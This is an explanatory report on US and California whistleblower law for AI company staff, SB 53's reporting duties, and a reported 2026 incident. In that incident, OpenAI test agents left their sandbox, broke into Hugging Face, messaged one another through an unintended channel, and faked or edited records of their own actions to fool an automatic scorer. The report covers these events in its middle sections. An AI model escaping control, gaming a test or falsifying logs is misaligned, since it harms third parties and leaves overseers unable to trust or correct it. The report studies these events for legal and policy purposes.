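# How the law treats AI risk evaluation and disclosures by AI company employees

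## Employee secrecy and whistleblower law before AI statutes

Whistleblower law limits an employer's power to punish workers who report wrongdoing or danger. At companies that build artificial intelligence (AI), such as OpenAI and Anthropic, much of what a worker might report comes from risk evaluation, which is testing or analysis meant to show what harm a model could do and whether its safeguards work. For example, testers may try to get a model to help with a weapon or to break into a computer network. The company owns the results and mostly decides who sees them. Its staff can therefore learn of a danger well before any regulator does, but their contracts forbid them to talk about it.

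No American statute dealt specifically with whistleblowers at AI companies until September 2025, when California enacted SB 53, its law on the most advanced AI models. Before then, employees had to rely on general employment, securities and trade-secret law, which still applies to them.

### At-will employment, confidentiality contracts and trade secrets

Most private-sector jobs in the United States are at-will. The employer may dismiss the worker for any reason the law does not forbid, or for no reason, and the worker may leave just as freely. California's Labor Code sets the same rule for any job without a fixed term. A dismissed employee therefore has to point to a law that forbids dismissal for that particular reason, and showing that the dismissal was unfair is not enough.

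California's courts have made one exception of their own, under which an employer who fires someone for a reason that violates public policy must pay damages. A standard jury instruction, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 2430. Wrongful Discharge in Violation of Public Policy* (2025), gives the example of firing a worker who refused to take part in price fixing. The policy must rest on a constitution, a statute or a regulation, not just on a judge's view that the firing was bad for the public.

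AI companies also impose secrecy by contract. A non-disclosure agreement forbids a worker to reveal whatever information the agreement defines as confidential. The definition can cover test results, launch dates and safety memos, even when they would be worth nothing to a competitor. A worker who breaks the agreement risks dismissal, a claim for damages and a court order to stop talking. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce such an agreement against someone who reported a crime, but a worker deciding whether to report can't rely on this, because the court decides only after the company has sued.

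Trade-secret law applies even to people who never signed a confidentiality agreement. A trade secret is information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. The weights of an AI model, the billions of numbers that training produces, clearly qualify. An evaluation report may qualify only in part. A rival might pay for the test method or for details of the model's design, but the bare finding that a model can help someone grow a pathogen is harder to describe as commercially valuable. The owner of a trade secret can sue for damages under state or federal law. Theft of trade secrets is also a federal crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison.

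### Five questions for any whistleblower law

Whether a worker can safely reveal something despite all this depends on the terms of whichever statute applies. Five questions bring those terms out:

1. Who is protected? Some laws cover only employees, others contractors and former staff as well.
2. For disclosing what? The subject may be any breach of law, one kind of breach such as fraud, or a danger to the public.
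3. To whom? A law may protect a report to a regulator and leave out the same report to a newspaper.
4. On what belief? The worker may need reasonable grounds, or good faith may be enough.
5. With what remedy? The worker might get the job back, or money, or only immunity from a lawsuit.

A report that meets the first four conditions is a protected disclosure, and harming the worker because of it is retaliation. Every condition must be met, so an employee who takes overwhelming evidence of a crime to the wrong recipient may have no more protection than employment at will provides.

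### California Labor Code section 1102.5

Section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code is the most important general law for staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, because both companies have their headquarters in San Francisco. It dates from 1984 and applies to every industry. The version in force since 2024 comes from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 497* (2023).

The section protects employees fairly broadly. An employer may not punish someone it merely suspects of having made a report or of being about to make one, or punish a worker for a report made in a former job. It also may not retaliate against a whistleblower's relative who works at the same company.

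Section 1102.5 generally excludes contractors. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* describes this exclusion as particularly significant, because AI companies often hire contractors for safety evaluations and for red-teaming, which means attacking a model on purpose to find its weaknesses. The section's definition of an employer does include some businesses that get their workers through another firm, so certain agency staff may have a claim. LawAI also thinks a contractor who works full-time for one company on a long contract could argue in court for the status of an employee. Neither route would do much for the staff of independent evaluators such as METR, which tests AI models for developers. If METR's staff report a developer to the state and the developer stops working with METR in response, section 1102.5 offers them very little protection, because the developer is not their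 employer.

The disclosure must concern a violation of a state or federal statute or of a local, state or federal rule. The section expressly protects reports made as part of an employee's ordinary duties. This matters for evaluators, whose job is to report bad results. Without those words, a company could argue that an evaluator who reported them was just doing the job and was not whistleblowing. The section also protects an employee who refuses to take part in an activity that would break the law.

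The list of protected disclosures does not include danger as such. The model jury instruction reproduced in Justia's *Whistleblower Protection* requires the employee to have reasonably believed that the disclosed policies were illegal. It excludes the disclosure of policies that an employee thinks "merely unwise, wasteful, gross misconduct, or the like".

The employee may report to a public agency, including the police, to a boss, or to a colleague who has the power to investigate or correct the problem. Testimony to a public body that is holding an inquiry also counts. The employee doesn't have to report internally first. In 2023 the California Supreme Court ruled that a report counts even when the recipient already knew about the violation. The list of recipients doesn't include journalists, outside evaluators, friends at other AI companies or the general public.

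The employee must have "reasonable cause to believe" that the information shows a violation. An employee who is reasonably mistaken about the facts, or even about the law, is still protected. But the belief must be about illegality, so a well-founded belief that a product will hurt people is not enough by itself.

An employee who meets all these conditions still has to prove why the employer acted, which is hard because few employers write down that they fired someone for whistleblowing. California addresses this problem with the contributing-factor test, which the state's Supreme Court explained in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes, Inc.* (Kruger, 2022). According to the opinion, Wallen Lawson stocked PPG's paint in a chain of home-improvement stores. He said his supervisor had ordered him to tint slow-selling paint the wrong colour, so that the store would have to sell it at a discount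 and PPG would not have to buy it back. Lawson complained twice to the company's ethics hotline. Some months later PPG fired him, and it could point to missed sales targets and poor assessments as the reason.

The trial court applied an older test, under which Lawson had to show that the stated reason was a pretext. He could not, and he lost. Justice Kruger held that this was the wrong test and that a 2003 statute had laid down a different one, with two steps:

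- The worker shows that it is more likely than not that the report was a contributing factor in the punishment. Other, legitimate factors may have contributed too.
- The employer must then show, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have done the same for legitimate, independent reasons had the worker reported nothing.

The second step sets a much higher standard of proof than the first. Most employees have middling performance records, and for them the difference between the two tests could easily decide the case.

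A worker who wins a private lawsuit can recover damages. Section 98.6 of the Labor Code adds reinstatement and lost wages. If the employer punished the worker within 90 days of the report, the section also creates a presumption in the worker's favour, which the employer can rebut. The employer also owes the worker a penalty of up to $10,000 per employee for each violation, and the court may make the employer pay the worker's lawyer. The worker can generally sue without first going to a state agency, according to *The profound potency of Labor Code section 1102.5(b)* in the lawyers' magazine Advocate. The worker can instead complain to the state's Labor Commissioner within one year, a deadline listed in *Laws that Prohibit Retaliation and Discrimination* from the California Department of Industrial Relations.

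LawAI calls the $10,000 penalty meagre, and it is for a company with billions in revenue. Damages are probably a more serious threat, because AI companies pay their employees well and much of that pay is in shares. But many employment contracts send disputes to private arbitration, where the public may never hear of them. California banned employers from requiring arbitration, but according to the Department of Industrial Relations, a court order now prevents the Labor Commissioner from enforcing the ban against agreements covered by federal arbitration law.

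Section 1102.5 also has an exception that could matter a great deal at an AI company. The section generally overrides confidentiality rules by barring employers from making or enforcing policies that stop employees from reporting violations to the government. But it does not apply to policies that protect trade secrets, or to an employer's action against an employee who violates the confidentiality of trade-secret information. An evaluator seems safe telling the attorney general in general terms that the company is breaking the law, but attaching the full technical report would let the company argue that the section does not apply at all. Employees cannot count on a court reading the exception narrowly, though it might well do so, since otherwise a company could defeat most reports by marking its documents secret.

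### Federal law on fraud, trade secrets and working conditions

Congress has mostly written whistleblower protection one industry at a time. The Congressional Research Service's *Compilation of Federal Whistleblower Protection Statutes* has separate entries for pipelines and transit systems, among many others. Congress has passed no such statute for AI. Four broader federal laws can cover AI staff. The answers to the five questions under each law follow, where "SEC" means the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator of investment markets.

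| Law | Who | For disclosing what | To whom | On what belief | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act (2002) | Staff of listed companies and, to some extent, of their contractors | Mail, wire, bank or securities fraud; breaches of SEC rules | A federal agency, Congress, a supervisor or an internal investigator | Reasonable belief in a violation | Reinstatement, back pay, legal costs |
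| Dodd-Frank Act (2010) | People who report to the SEC, whether or not their company has a listing | Violations of securities law | The SEC | Reasonable belief in a possible violation | Reinstatement, double back pay, legal costs |
| 18 U.S.C. 1833(b) (2016) | Any individual, including contractors | Trade secrets, for the sole purpose of reporting a suspected violation of law | A government official or a lawyer, in confidence; a court, under seal | Suspicion of a violation | Immunity from trade-secret claims and charges |
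| National Labor Relations Act (1935) | Employees, but not supervisors or independent contractors | Pay and working conditions | Colleagues, unions, agencies, the press | No set standard, but deliberate or reckless falsehoods lose protection | Reinstatement and back pay |

The two securities statutes overlap, but which one an employee can use depends partly on whether the company is public. Sarbanes-Oxley applies to companies that have registered securities with the SEC or must file regular reports with it, which for most companies starts when they go public. Dodd-Frank has no such limit, because private companies can defraud their investors too. But the US Supreme Court held in 2018 that Dodd-Frank protects only people who have reported to the SEC. An employee of a private company who discovers a fraud on investors and tells only a supervisor therefore has no protection under either statute.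 Once the company goes public, Sarbanes-Oxley protects an employee who makes the same internal report. It also lets the employee take the claim to court despite an arbitration clause signed in advance, and it uses a contributing-factor test much like California's.

Anthropic came under Sarbanes-Oxley only recently. Its shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). OpenAI has not listed. It submitted confidential preliminary paperwork in June, as reported in ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026), but that does not by itself bring a company under Sarbanes-Oxley. In September its chief executive ruled out a listing in 2026, telling Fortune that it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public", according to Garfinkle's *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been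 pushed to 2027* (2026). For now, an Anthropic employee who reports securities fraud to a manager has federal protection, while an OpenAI employee is safer reporting it to the SEC.

An SEC rule adopted under Dodd-Frank forbids impeding anyone from contacting the agency about a possible violation, including by enforcing a confidentiality agreement. The rule applies to private companies too, and whistleblowers relied on it in a 2024 complaint about OpenAI's contracts.

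The trade-secret immunity prevents the owner of a secret from suing under trade-secret law and prosecutors from bringing charges. It does not prevent the employer from firing the worker. It also does not mention claims for breach of contract, so a company could still try to sue under the non-disclosure agreement. An employer must describe the immunity in its confidentiality contracts, or refer in them to a policy that does. An employer that omits this loses only the right to extra damages and legal fees if it later sues that worker. Because section 1102.5 has an exception for trade secrets, a California employee who hands a secret document to the attorney general as evidence of a crime may be immune from a trade-secret suit under federal law and still lose the job with no remedy under state law.

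The National Labor Relations Act is the only one of the four that can protect a conversation with a journalist. It gives employees, with or without a union, the right to act together over pay and working conditions. One person's private grievance does not usually qualify, though one person who speaks for a group can be protected. The issue must concern the employees' own working lives. In 2004 the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the Act, denied protection to nursing-home staff who had phoned a state hotline about excessive heat, because their complaint concerned the patients. Section 232.5 of California's Labor Code has a similar rule. An employer may not punish an employee for disclosing information about working conditions or demand a promise not to disclose it. The section does not require employees to act together, but it does not permit them to reveal trade secrets or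 other proprietary information.

### A dangerous model and no broken law

Suppose an evaluator at an AI company in San Francisco tests a new model before its release. She finds that it gives serious help with a biological weapon by spotting and correcting the mistakes that would otherwise stop an amateur. She reports this to her manager. The company reads her report but decides that the commercial case is stronger and releases the model. Assume that this breaks no law, because no statute requires the company to hold the model back and it has told customers and investors nothing false about the test. She then writes to the state attorney general, attaches her report, and loses her job.

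Section 1102.5 covers her as an employee, and both her manager and the attorney general are proper recipients. Her claim fails on the second question because she disclosed a danger, not a violation of law. The belief standard could protect her only if she had reasonably believed that the release was illegal. Perversely, an evaluator who reasonably misunderstands the law is therefore better protected than one who understands it. Even if she had believed the release was illegal, the company could invoke the trade-secret exception because she attached the report. A claim for wrongful discharge in violation of public policy seems unlikely to succeed. She could cite the criminal laws on biological weapons as evidence of public policy, but the company has not violated them or asked her to.

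Neither securities statute protects her. Sarbanes-Oxley does not apply if she works for OpenAI, because the company is not listed. It does apply if she works for Anthropic, but she has no fraud to report. Dodd-Frank would protect her only if she reported a breach of securities law to the SEC in writing, and there has been no breach. If the company had assured its investors that testing had found nothing serious, however, her report would be evidence of a possible fraud, and the same email sent to the SEC could be a protected disclosure. Her protection would then depend entirely on what the company had told shareholders, and the weapon would be relevant only as proof that it had lied.

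Trade-secret law makes her position worse. The federal immunity covers disclosures made solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law, and she suspects none. If the report contains trade secrets, the company can sue her as well as fire her. Labour law does not help her either, because she acted alone and the people in danger are not her colleagues. She might have had a case if she and the other evaluators had complained jointly about, for example, pressure to finish their tests in too few days. The law would then protect them for talking about their workload, but the test result would remain confidential.

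Had she been a contractor, section 1102.5 would probably have failed her on the first question, before anyone asked what she had found.

The example is only slightly artificial. LawAI notes that new kinds of AI risk often involve no clear violation of law, so people must be able to report dangers if anyone is to step in early. New York's general whistleblower law does cover dangers to the public, and SB 53 has since protected some safety staff in California who report the most serious ones.

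Even under the older law, she might have been protected if her employer sold to the government. A federal statute, 10 U.S.C. 4701, protects employees of defence contractors who disclose certain kinds of information to a member of Congress, an inspector general or a few other officials. The text published by the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General lists "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety" separately from violations of law. *Federal Contractor and Grantee Whistleblowing*, guidance from the House Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds, lists the same ground for employees of other federal contractors. An AI company's employee could plausibly be covered, since the Pentagon awarded contracts to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI in 2025.

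It is unclear whether the danger must relate to the government contract. Every other item on the defence list mentions a contract, a grant or public money, and this one does not, which suggests that Congress meant it to cover dangers unrelated to any of them. An employer would argue that a law about contractors concerns the work they do under contract, and so does not cover a model sold to the general public. The evaluator would also have had to write to Congress or an inspector general instead of the state attorney general.

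## The 2026 Hugging Face incident and the law on evaluating and reporting AI risk

The evaluator in that example had a worrying test result but no legal violation to report. In a more serious case in July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's servers. California's SB 53, in force since January, requires developers to report certain incidents to the state, but state officials concluded that this incident did not qualify.

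### The attack and its disclosure

OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack. It ran them as agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks without a person directing each step, in a test environment that should have had no internet access. It had switched off the filters that stop its released models from carrying out cyberattacks so that it could see the models' full abilities. Over several days, without anyone telling them to, the agents reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where researchers and companies share AI models and datasets.

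METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages through a channel OpenAI had not meant them to have, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thinks they did so mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agents behind the intrusion were its own. Hugging Face found that they had accessed five customer datasets but no other customer-facing material, as reported in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

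On 26 August, OpenAI published a longer account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which traced the trouble back to May, when agents in training first left messages for one another and reached the internet. An internal team saw signs of both in late May. The leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand what those signs meant, so they fixed part of the problem and testing resumed. The attack on Hugging Face began within a week, about six weeks after OpenAI employees had seen the warning signs.

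### METR and Redwood Research's six days at OpenAI

OpenAI invited two outside organisations to investigate: METR and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of AI systems that might misbehave. Two METR employees and one Redwood employee did the work. They were originally due to spend two days on OpenAI's premises at the end of July. After they questioned how OpenAI had assembled the data and pointed out gaps in it, OpenAI invited them back twice in August, bringing the total to six days. They studied about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files, relying heavily on AI agents to read them. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at roughly $400,000.

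OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the events of May and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. It also excluded from the scope how it had investigated the incident and what it planned to fix. METR could describe these terms, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information from the report. METR states that, except where it notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. METR also admits that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected some of its drafting and editing decisions.

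Casar, a Democratic congressman, criticised the limits in a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, writing that six days of supervised access for "hand-picked investigators" was no substitute for publishing the records (Casar, 2026). Nathan Calvin of the policy group Encode AI told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that METR's report was good but hardly touched on OpenAI's failures as an organisation.

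The complaint about scope is stronger than the complaint about the number of days. METR praised OpenAI's openness and got enough material to reconstruct in detail what the agents did. But a regulator would mainly want to know who at OpenAI knew what and when, and whether they responded properly. The terms excluded those questions, so more days on the same terms would not have answered them. OpenAI's own technical report covers the whole period, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), so for May and late July the public has only the company's account.

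OpenAI answered Casar on 31 August by citing material that was already public: a conference talk, its own account, METR's report and some technical reports. Casar called this insufficient because it included no logs and no count of earlier escapes. Outside investigators also depend on contacts inside the company, and in October OpenAI dismissed a safety researcher who had dealt with METR.

### Incidents that came out later

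In early September researchers reported that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's had taken over an abandoned German website and used it for weeks to exchange messages. The researchers found nearly 20,000 posts. In a letter to Altman, Democratic senator Blumenthal (2026) noted that the researchers believed OpenAI had known by June and had cut off the agents' access. He asked why the company had not disclosed this.

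In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which opened a lawsuit against OpenAI in November, alleges that the company admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents. The count doesn't show how serious the undisclosed incidents were, and some may have been trivial. Blumenthal's letter quotes an OpenAI employee who told Time magazine that "internally,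 related incidents have been happening for a while".

### What SB 53 requires of developers

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) sets out the evaluation and reporting duties in sections 22757.10 to 22757.16 of the state's Business and Professions Code. The duties apply to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. The heavier duties apply only to large frontier developers, whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

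The act doesn't name any companies, but OpenAI and Anthropic are clearly large frontier developers. Google, Meta and xAI very probably are too, since they train models on a similar scale and the revenue of their wider corporate groups counts. Developers rarely publish how much computing power they use, so outsiders have to estimate it. The definition has no exception for foreign companies, so the biggest Chinese developers may technically qualify.

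| Duty | Who | What | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk framework | Large developers | How the company sets danger thresholds, tests for them, applies safeguards, uses outside evaluators and responds to incidents | Always on its website; review at least yearly |
| Transparency report | All frontier developers | Basic facts about the model; large developers add summaries of their risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators | By the release of a new or substantially modified model |
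| Internal-use summary | Large developers | Any assessment of catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models | To the state every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company sets |
| Incident report | All frontier developers | The date, why the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use | To the state within 15 days of discovery |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

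A large developer must publish its framework and follow it, so it violates the law if it breaks a promise the framework makes. But the company chooses what to promise, and it can weaken a promise if it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development near certain danger points, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

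A company must publish a transparency report when it releases a model, and OpenAI never meant to release the model that led the attack on Hugging Face. The framework and the internal-use summary do cover unreleased models like that one. The framework must describe how the company assesses and manages catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The summary covers "any assessment" the company has made of that risk, but the summary requirement sets no minimum standard for the assessment. Arnold and Llerena (2026) warn in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that rules of this type reward a company for assessing less.

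The act also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it, and large developers may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. A developer may redact what it must from its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify each redaction, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

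A large developer that breaks these rules faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the attorney general can sue for it. The act also imposes duties on smaller frontier developers but sets no penalty for them. Outsiders can't easily see whether the act is being enforced. In February a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had broken the act when it released its model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputed this, and the attorney general's office would not tell Fortune (2026) whether it was investigating.

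### Was the attack a critical safety incident?

The duty to report depends on two definitions. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of these things:

- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
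- commits a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

The definition leaves out risks from information that is already public and from lawful federal activity. A fall in a company's share price is not property damage.

A critical safety incident is any of four events:

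1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model uses deception against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

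No court appears to have interpreted these definitions, so how they apply to the attack on Hugging Face is unsettled. Except where a source is named, the interpretations here are this report's own.

Tampering with model weights is the easiest to rule out. Even if the agents reached weights when they broke into OpenAI's own systems, nobody died or was injured as a result.

The question of catastrophic harm is a little less simple, because the agents did two of the things on the list: they carried out a cyberattack without human oversight and evaded their developer's control. Arnold and Llerena read the act to mean that a catastrophic risk materialises when mass harm happens, and nothing suggests losses anywhere near $1 billion. One could argue that the risk materialises as soon as a model behaves this way, so that any harm that follows is enough, but that reading is less natural.

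OpenAI plainly lost control of its agents, but again nobody was hurt, and property damage does not make a loss of control reportable. If an escaped model wiped out a company's data, its developer would not have to report it on this ground.

The remaining question is whether the agents deceived OpenAI. Arnold and Llerena wrote in July that this was arguable, but outsiders could not yet tell whether the agents had tried to hide anything. METR's August report provided evidence that they had. The agents researched how to fake, edit or delete the records of their own actions, and they successfully faked something in about 7% of the records METR evaluated, always on a small scale. OpenAI could reply that the agents wanted to fool an automatic scorer, not the people supervising them. This distinction seems weak, because the scorer was OpenAI's and investigators later had to rely on the same records.

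KQED reported that the act "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena disagree, and the wording supports them. The exclusion applies to evaluations designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning deception of the developer, but OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking.

The hardest thing to establish is materially increased catastrophic risk. As Arnold and Llerena point out, nearly every improvement in a model's abilities raises the risk somewhat, and this incident caused no injuries and limited financial loss. But the act requires only a demonstration of increased risk, and OpenAI itself called the incident a "warning shot" and evidence that AI agents can now "take dangerous actions that no human directed". Those statements would make it harder for OpenAI to argue in court that the incident did not demonstrate increased risk. On the evidence available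 since August, the case that OpenAI had to report the attack is at least as strong as the case against.

### What OpenAI told the state

California officials disagreed. Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. METR's findings on faked records came out 16 days later. In September, a spokesperson for the office still said that the act was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

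No public record shows whether OpenAI filed a report anyway. The act exempts incident reports from public-records requests. Legislators may see them, but possibly with trade secrets blacked out (CalMatters, 2025). From 2027 the office must produce an anonymized yearly summary. KQED reports that OpenAI told Bloomberg it had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities. Casar complained that OpenAI's August reply to Congress did not name any of these authorities.

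A report might have added little here, because OpenAI had announced the attack within days and the act requires only "a short and plain statement" of what happened. A broader duty to report would have mattered more for the German website and the Australian portal, which OpenAI had not announced.

### Subpoenas, letters and a lawsuit

Other authorities could investigate without relying on SB 53. In August, a coalition of 15 states demanded information from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) issued a subpoena on August 24. California opened a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena on September 30.

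On the same day, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible dangers to consumers. The Associated Press's *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026) cites a New York Post report that the inquiry had been under way for months. By mid-October, the FTC had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Washenko's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* (2026).

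Members of Congress asked sharper questions, but their letters had less force because a single member cannot compel a company to answer. Casar asked how often models had reached the internet without permission, how OpenAI had classified their danger beforehand, and which authorities it had told. Blumenthal asked for a list of every escape and whether OpenAI had refused any request from METR. He also cited the incident in arguing for his bill to require independent audits.

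California sued on 16 November. The complaint's title page cites the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and its public nuisance law, both much older than SB 53. The attorney general alleges, but has not yet proved, that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, broke its own internal policies and obstructed the investigation by answering subpoenas with blog posts and heavily edited documents. The state is asking the court to order the defendants to stop these practices, give up any profits from them and each pay $2,500 per violation.

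Some unfair-competition claims resemble the rules in SB 53, California's AI law, against misleading statements and against departing from a published framework. But the state does not have to prove 50 casualties or a deceptive model in an unfair-competition case, so the older unfair-competition law suits this incident better than SB 53.

### Does the law lag behind AI?

SB 53 did not cover the first big AI safety incident, though California's legislators had foreseen the danger. The act's opening findings list AI-enabled hacking and loss of control among the dangers, and it took effect six months before the attack. SB 1047, an earlier bill by the same author, State Senator Scott Wiener, would have gone further by requiring yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down. OpenAI's leaders opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Wiener, who is hardly neutral, told Mission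 Local that SB 1047 would have covered the attack. SB 53's high thresholds look more like the result of a political compromise than a failure of foresight. OpenAI has since asked California to toughen the act, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

The criticism that the law lags behind is fairer for evaluation. No US law prescribes which tests a developer must run, who must run them or what result must stop a release. SB 53 requires large developers to describe their own approach and then follow it. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that President Trump has laid out a federal framework under which the companies regulate themselves. The European Union does require developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them.

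OpenAI decided for itself how to respond to the attack. It paused some training for two weeks afterward (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). It later paused some internal work on a new model, Astra, which had crossed one of the company's danger thresholds for cyberattacks (Fortune, 2026). If OpenAI's framework promised a pause of that kind, SB 53 made the promise binding, but OpenAI had chosen what to promise.

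There is a good argument against writing specific tests into law, and the test in this incident supports it. The test, a benchmark called ExploitGym, had 898 tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them, and METR found that some tasks were impossible by mistake. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed in their messages, so a flawed test seems to have helped drive them to cheat. If a legislature had made ExploitGym compulsory in 2025, it would have written that flaw into law. Arnold and Llerena add that some kinds of incident will become less worth reporting once people understand them. They also note that METR favours reports at regular intervals over reports tied to a release, because an approaching release date encourages companies to rush their assessments.

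All of this supports flexible rules, but not necessarily letting the companies adjust them. Arnold and Llerena would give a public agency limited power to write and revise the reporting rules. SB 53 gives state agencies very little such power. The Office of Emergency Services may decide which federal rules can substitute for the state's reporting duties. From 2027, the Department of Technology must review three definitions every year (frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer), but it can only recommend changes. Newsom's office told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated", but the yearly review does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident, which, in the state's view, kept the attack outside the act.

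### What an employee could have reported in June

Suppose someone on the OpenAI team that noticed the agents in late May had wanted to tell the state in June. Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code would have covered this person as an employee. They could properly have reported to the attorney general or to the Office of Emergency Services, which also takes incident reports from any member of the public.

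The employee would have needed reasonable cause to believe that OpenAI was breaking the law. OpenAI might have violated SB 53 by departing from its published framework or by misleading the public about its safeguards. The agents' break-ins might also have been crimes, as Blumenthal suggests, though prosecutors would struggle to show that OpenAI intended them. Failing to report a critical safety incident also violates SB 53, so a narrow definition of such incidents limits what employees can safely disclose. Because the definition is debatable, an employee who made an honest mistake about it would probably still have had reasonable cause. SB 53 separately protects some safety staff who report a catastrophic danger even when no law has been broken.

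Proof would have been the harder problem. The best evidence was the agents' own records, which OpenAI treats as valuable property. It let METR publish only thirty verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, on intellectual-property grounds. Sending the full records to the attorney general would have risked falling within section 1102.5's exception for trade secrets, and a written description would have been less convincing.

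## Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal and how AI companies punish leaks

In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on one of its safety teams. The company told its staff that he had leaked confidential information. He says a major reason was a memo about weak security he had sent to board members.

### The memo and the shared document

Most of what the public knows about the dismissal comes from Aschenbrenner, who described it in a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He had been an early member of OpenAI's superalignment team, which was looking for ways to control AI systems whose work is too complex for people to check.

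In 2023 Aschenbrenner wrote an internal memo arguing that OpenAI's security was "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing model weights or important algorithms. He showed it to a few colleagues and a couple of senior leaders, who mostly told him it was helpful. A few weeks later, after a major security incident at OpenAI, he sent the memo to a couple of board members. Within days he learned that the leadership was very unhappy about this, apparently because the board had pressed them on security. Human resources gave him an official warning. He says someone there told him it was racist to worry about espionage by the Chinese Communist Party.

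OpenAI accused Aschenbrenner of leaking a different document. He had spent a day in 2023 writing down ideas about the safety and security measures needed on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. He sent the document to three outside researchers for comments. He says he first removed a reference to a future computing cluster, and that a link to internal slides did not work for outsiders. When he asked what in the document was confidential, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. That date was hardly secret, because the company had already announced a four-year plan for the superalignment team.

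Shortly before the dismissal, a lawyer asked Aschenbrenner about his views on AGI and the security it needed, his and his team's loyalty to the company, and his actions in November 2023, when the board fired Sam Altman and Altman returned within days. Aschenbrenner was one of the few employees who had not signed a letter supporting Altman. OpenAI then spoke to some of his colleagues, searched his files and found the shared document, by then more than six months old. It accused him of being unforthcoming because he had not at first remembered who received the document. It also objected that he had told outsiders AGI would become a government project. He says OpenAI told him it would have given him only a warning if he had not already received one over the memo.

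OpenAI has said much less. It did not respond to Transformer's request for comment for *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*, published the day after the interview. In July 2024, a spokeswoman told the New York Times that the concerns Aschenbrenner raised had not led to his departure and that the company disagreed with his description of its security.

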